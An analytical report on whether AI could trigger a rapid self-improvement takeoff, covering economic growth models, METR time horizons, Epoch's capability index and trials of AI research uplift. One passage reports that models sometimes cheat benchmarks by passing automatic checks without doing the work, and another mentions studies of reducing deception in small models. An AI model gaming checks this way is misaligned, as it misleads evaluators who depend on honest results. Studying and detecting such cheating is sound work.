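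Nobody knows how much of this progress came from better data, either. Ho and Whitfill say a software explosion could be less likely if most of it did. AI can produce its own training data where it can check the answers, for example by writing many mathematics problems and keeping only those with verified solutions. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this seems to work fairly well in mathematics and coding. According to the article, AI will probably need fundamentally new methods before it can learn efficiently from small amounts of data, an ability that matters most in fields where answers are hard to check.

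Even perfect data might not make the underlying model's predictions reliable, because economists designed it for whole economies, in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year. A software explosion would multiply those inputs many times over within a few years, far outside anything in the historical record. The model also places no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts that an unlimited number of them would make unlimited progress almost immediately. In practice, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

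Ho and Whitfill therefore want researchers to run experiments rather than rely only on historical statistics. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they innovate. If those with little compute did nearly as well, compute would be less of a bottleneck than the two-thirds figure implies. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or vary data and algorithms separately to measure how much each contributes. They also suggest checking whether most advances come from the companies with the most compute or from the same few people.

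Few organisations can run these experiments, because testing whether an idea works at the scale of a leading model requires enough computing power for such a model. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, but they think little more can be learned from existing data.

### Diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with AI doing all the research. He expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but doubts there will be a runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also warns that better data could change the result and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

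Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from the same month implies a much smaller shortfall, less than a factor of two. Two serious estimates of the same loop can therefore differ several-fold, so an analyst should not rely heavily on either.

Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Researchers may have used the extra tokens to choose better experiments or analyse them more thoroughly, and the supply of chips would limit the number of experiments anyway.

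Naam also compares AI's performance on OpenAI's own research tasks with its performance on benchmarks. On the OpenAI tasks, models worked without human help 80% of the time only when the task would have taken a person about 15 minutes. METR's comparable figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was three hours on coding tasks, though Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different. The comparison bears more on how soon AI will automate research than on what happens afterwards, since a loop that started later could still accelerate.

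In his October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions whether huge numbers of AI researchers would help as much as takeoff models assume. He says Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if nothing else changes. The experiments he reviews suggest that returns on hard problems are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from one agent to ten helps as much as going from one million to ten million.

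Those experiments are mostly evidence about how much a larger team helps with a single hard problem. A research programme also has thousands of separate problems, and Naam agrees that more agents can solve many problems faster. Whether that is enough for a self-sustaining loop depends on how much of AI progress comes from small, separate improvements and how much from rare conceptual advances. Naam expects such a loop to need conceptual advances. *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will weaken the loop because adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

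The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at research spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from an economic model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

That finding does not rule out an explosion, because ideas can get harder to find while r remains well above 1. Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a study by Nick Bloom and three other economists, who found that keeping up this pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. Over 40 years, the number of transistors doubles 20 times at that pace, while an 18-fold increase in research is a little over four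 doublings, so r for chips is nearly 5.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the sceptics are too quick to assume that gradual progress will continue. He points to mathematics, where language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel argues that AI research is similar because much of it is persistently trying ideas and combining methods from neighbouring fields, with results a computer can check.

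He adds that today's models already work about ten times as fast as people. Since they can also run through nights and weekends, he estimates that each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as companies have now.

Mathematics is a good precedent for how suddenly AI could become skilled at research, but a weaker one for what happens next. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, while checking an idea for training a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel's argument is therefore a stronger reply to doubts about whether AI can do the work than to the compute objection.

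The skills might not transfer to other work, either. Robin Hanson returned to his old debate with Yudkowsky in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, where he considers whether an AI that is superhuman in a few fields can easily learn the rest. He bets that it can't, because he thinks clever people mostly have better brain hardware, not a few general tricks. He notes that total spending on programmers' wages has not noticeably risen. Economists would expect it to rise if AI had greatly increased programmers' productivity.

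Newer evidence has weakened one of the sceptics' claims, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports some sceptics' reply that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Even a lasting doubling of the pace would not show that the loop sustains itself.

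### From capability to output

Even if the loop works and AI becomes superhuman at many tasks, the effect on the economy depends heavily on the tasks that AI still can't do.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half doing paperwork and half looking after people, and every service needs equal amounts of both. If AI takes over all the paperwork, the 50 clerks can move into care and output doubles. Output can't rise further, however good AI becomes at paperwork, until something makes carers more productive. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links".

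If AI makes a share s of all work free and the remaining tasks are unchanged, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. That limit is 1.25 times the old level when 20% of work is automated, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes at the end, when AI takes over the last and probably most difficult tasks.

Spending also shifts. In the example, paperwork falls from half of all spending to none, leaving care as the whole economy. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease. Where productivity grows slowly, prices rise relative to everything else, partly because employers have to match the wages that workers could earn elsewhere. An automated industry can therefore become far more productive while its share of the economy shrinks. Even an extremely useful AI product may earn investors little if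 competition pushes its price down towards its cost.

Some sceptics use simpler arithmetic. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies. It calculates that if AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20%. That gain assumes that people want twice as much of those industries' goods and services. If people want them in fixed proportion to everything else, total output would rise by only about 11%. But the calculation also assumes that AI does little for the other 80% of the economy, which believers in a takeoff dispute.

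Medicine has particularly clear weak links. Garicano told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Even so, he expects AI to be about as big a change as the industrial revolution.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones places the likely outcome between an economic explosion and business as usual. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that weak links will slow AI's effects without cancelling them. If AI eventually automates nearly all of those links, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year. Jones has been a paid employee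 of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but according to the translation, the company first approached him after he had finished the paper.

AI company leaders often predict much faster economic growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They also note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

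Both sides can accept weak links and still reach very different forecasts, because much of this disagreement is about how fast automation spreads. In the simple formula above, raising the automated share of work from 50% to 90% allows output to grow fivefold. If that takes 40 years, output grows by about 4% a year, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. If it takes ten years, output grows by about 17% a year, which is more than Amodei predicts.

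In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect the slower path. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because firms had to reorganise their work. Good benchmark results are only the start of that process, because organisations also need reliable products, staff who know how to use them and rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

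Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton that evaluates AI agents, restated the view in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, and he names recursive self-improvement as a possible one. But he also thinks no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His view is therefore compatible with rapid progress inside AI companies and conflicts mainly with the claim that the whole economy would quickly follow.

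Epoch AI's GATE model shows how growth could be much faster. It combines models of how computing power improves AI, how AI automates tasks, and how the economy grows when people decide how much to invest. Investment matters because machines that do people's work can also help produce more machines. Suppose machines could do every job, and each year produced goods worth half their own cost. If people reinvested 40% of that output in new machines, the economy would grow by 20% a year before wear and tear. Human workers can't multiply this way, which is one reason economies have never grown so fast for long.

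The result depends on machines being able to do almost everything. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit output again, and each extra machine adds less than the last. Faster automation also requires investors to pay for chips and power stations before they earn a return.

So far, the economy has changed little. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes fairly strong productivity growth and no significant disruption to employment, even though AI can now solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Weak links could explain the small economic effect, but so could slow adoption or limits to what greater intelligence can achieve.

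Imas, who now studies the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, suggests another reason. He, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg argue that economic change depends both on how skilled each AI agent is and on how well agents work together in organisations. Most benchmarks don't measure the latter. The three expect AI's effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

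## What benchmark trends show

Growth models need a measure of how fast AI is improving. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many AI models. An ordinary benchmark covers only a few years of progress, because the best models soon get almost everything right. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cover longer periods. Both have risen faster since 2024, but neither can show whether the faster pace will cause further acceleration.

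### How METR builds a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. The shortest tasks take people a few seconds, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the longest at about 30 hours. One task, which takes a programmer about eight hours, is to speed up software for testing stock-trading methods.

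METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results, which amounts to

odds of success = (H / t)^b

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are even. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H / 4^(1/b). If H is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 16-hour tasks half the time and four-hour tasks 80% of the time.

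The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

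### The series so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table combines estimates from that release with later ones for two Anthropic models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
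| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from before March 2026, when METR corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%.

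The doubling time depends heavily on when the trend starts. METR put it at 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a November 2026 MIT Technology Review article that gives a doubling time of four months, which is between METR's two faster figures.

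The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same.

Equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time tasks take people. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

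This probably exaggerates the acceleration in 2024. The horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released that May, to about 40 minutes for o1, released in December, and most of that rise was across the easy stretch. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the acceleration, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025. Between that model and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

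The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimates of human time are all too long by the same factor, the horizons are too, but the doubling time doesn't change.

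An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, its times for those tasks understate how long a typical expert would take, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI's index solves a different problem, which is how to compare models that took different tests. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as

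expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the values together. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but models released between them took some of the tests that each of them took, and those link the two. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores have any meaning.

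The formula also explains why percentages on a single test are a poor guide to the pace of progress. If capability rises by the same amount each quarter, a model's score on one benchmark could go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress would seem to speed up and then stall, even though its pace was constant.

Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* give these scores for four leading OpenAI models:

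| Model | Release | ECI score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The apparent steady acceleration in the last column depends on GPT-5. A straight line from o1 to GPT-6 Astra rises by about 14 points a year, and GPT-5 is less than two points below it. Epoch's trend for the best models since September 2024 is also 14 points a year. So the public index shows faster progress than in 2023, but little sign that the pace has kept rising since.

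*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That trend starts in the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so a low starting point could explain some of the difference.

The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because programming counts for a lot in both measures.

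### A single step or a continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested several explanations of the faster pace. Its four measures of capability were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date.

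A curve with more parameters can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions against later models, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on their prediction errors in the six months after the data used for each fit.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

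WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not concentrated their training on tasks of that kind. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change.

A single change of pace and a continuing acceleration can look almost identical for years. In this invented example, one index rises by 8 points a year until a new training method doubles its pace after 18 months, while the other accelerates continuously.

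| Years from start | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change of pace | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 128 | 152 | 168 |
| Continuing acceleration | 100 | 103 | 108 | 113 | 120 | 128 | 159 | 185 |

For the first two and a half years, the indexes stay within about a point of each other, which is within the error of most capability scores. By year five the gap is 17 points, more than a year of progress even at the faster pace.

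Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause of the 2024 acceleration than AI research done by AI. Even in early 2025, after the acceleration had begun, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Companies had used little computing power for reinforcement learning and could increase that amount very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of the computing power used for training, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the faster pace may not last.

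If a self-sustaining loop has begun, benchmark trends should show a further acceleration after the one in 2024. The public ECI shows little sign of this. Anthropic's own index is similarly ambiguous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the results for the company's public models could fit a single acceleration, but argues that the results for its unreleased models cannot.

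### Extending the line to a month of work

Many forecasts rely on extending METR's trend. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take about 10 months, until around January 2027, if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and about 22 months, until around January 2028, if it doubles every 196 days.

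Errors in the starting point matter less. A horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move the date by three and a half months on the faster trend and by about eight months on the slower one. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest value.

The required success rate matters more. Published estimates put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at three to four hours. From four hours, a one-month horizon is 5.4 doublings away, which would take 16 months on the faster trend and 35 on the slower one. It's also less clear that the 80% horizon has followed the faster trend.

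None of these dates would mark the arrival of AI that can do a month of anyone's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and don't require consulting colleagues, whereas month-long projects usually involve other people and often change goals. METR also times people who are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be, and expects that professionals who already know the project would often need less time.

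### Running out of hard tasks

The extrapolation starts where METR's measurements become unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those; the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated.

To estimate a model's horizon accurately, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. When few failures remain, each one has a large effect on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. That model's score was twice the previous leader's, but the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had accelerated.

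Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 to time one person on one 160-hour task, if it could find a programmer willing to spend a month on it. *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars. If the horizon doubles every four months, tasks twice as long would stay useful for only about four more months.

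FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how fast models can exhaust a hard test. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath questions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version in September, then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after launching it.

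That is striking evidence of mathematical ability, and it answers doubts that AI could do such work. It is much weaker evidence of a rapid takeoff. Steady progress would also produce an S-shaped rise in scores from 5% to 95%, so the rapid rise doesn't show that progress accelerated. The test can also no longer measure how much better the next model is. As with Navier–Stokes, success in mathematics doesn't answer the compute objection.

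### Reliability and tasks that are hard to grade

A 50% success rate can be useful or useless, depending on whether someone checks the output. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the example of a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. In research, someone can review each result and discard the failures. If the output goes straight to a customer, the system may need to succeed between 95% and 99.9% of the time.

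On the fitted curve, a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours make the odds of success inversely proportional to the length of the task. A 99% chance of success would then require tasks of about 10 minutes. This is only a rough illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. But the calculation suggests why a model with an impressive horizon may still need close supervision.

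Models sometimes cheat by passing a task's automatic check without doing the work, which can make them look more capable than they are. METR uses AI and keyword searches to find these runs, and human reviewers rescore them where necessary. When METR built version 1.1, it also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any cheating it misses counts as success, and a few false successes on the longest tasks could raise the horizon a great deal.

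The larger problem is that easily graded tasks are also the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best where a computer can check them. Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR found that time horizons also grew exponentially in several other fields, though their lengths differed greatly. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when software ran a fixed check.

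This bias matters less for takeoff, because the loop needs only the skills used in AI research. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March, while Mythos Preview had already reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's benchmark.

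METR has begun to test models on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest evaluations on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's summary, progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

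Models are also improving at this work. METR rated some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

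## What controlled experiments show about AI speeding up research

Benchmarks test AI on its own, but a takeoff also depends on uplift, which is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Simply comparing tasks done with and without AI can give a misleading estimate of uplift, because people tend to use AI where they expect it to help. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who may use AI, or on which tasks.

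Some early trials found that AI saved time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But a task set by researchers may need less background knowledge than a programmer's own work, which would give AI an advantage.

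### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs they already wanted to fix and features they wanted to add, then predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on a given task. There were 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

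Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger cuts, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. It performed poorly on large, complex codebases and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Its work was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also overestimated how much it would help. Most of these conditions don't apply to someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

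AI coding tools have improved so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but two other findings still matter. One is the developers' misjudgement, because much of the later evidence from AI companies consists of employees' own estimates. The other is that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI, so a company that measured productivity in lines of code would have recorded a large gain even though the work had slowed down.

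### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the first results in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
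| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. But METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks in the trial were no longer typical. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

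Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and two 20-hour tasks that AI would cut to two hours each. AI would reduce the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the two long tasks, the trial will show no effect.

Some developers also could no longer say how long a single task had taken, because they started an agent and then worked on something unrelated until it finished. METR now considers the results an unreliable measure of current uplift.

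*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. That fits METR's suspicion that the tasks developers never submitted would have raised the average speed-up, but no reanalysis can measure those tasks.

Surveys are easier to run than experiments but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial, which found a slowdown, was under way in March 2025. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey asked different people about value rather than speed. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had that trial in mind.

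METR is considering other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would remove some of the bias from missing tasks, but the developers who rely most on AI would be even less likely to join. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to study these developers, whose uplift matters most for takeoff.

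### AI research with a score to improve

Other tests measure how well AI agents do research tasks. They use much newer models than the trials did, but none of them compares researchers working with AI to similar researchers working without it, so they don't show how much agents speed up a research team.

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

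The models can be compared fairly because they all get the same task. There is no control group, and the human figure is only a reference point, since it gives the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, not the best speed-up a person could achieve. Anthropic also warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

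Anthropic had also tested agents on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

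*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, followed in August 2026. It tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the scores. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, and the gains held up on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

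For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

Those figures exaggerate the agents' advantage. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts on each problem, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the figures as a direct comparison. Some of the agents' methods may also have had hidden drawbacks. Models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, though never by enough to fail the study's fairly imprecise check.

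The study also included a better-controlled comparison. In 30 runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, which suggests that an experienced researcher's starting idea adds little once someone has defined the problem and how to score it. The second set was a control for testing whether human direction helps agents, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents help people.

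In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural test, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Using one model to help train a more capable one is part of recursive self-improvement, but Sonnet improved Opus's behaviour rather than its abilities.

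### AI research without one

Much research has no score to improve, so someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of work, using two papers whose authors had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a two and the other a one on a scale of one to six, both clear rejections.

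The agents did all the engineering without human help. They fixed problems with their computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents were much weaker at deciding what to do. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents discarded the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. In a repeat of one experiment, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

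This study has no control group either, since nobody gave human researchers the same six days. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher might also have failed to produce a publishable paper in six days. But a short deadline can't explain why the agents gave up on their best ideas so early and left so much money unspent. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

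Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, but METR came to a similar view after studying the leading models inside four AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

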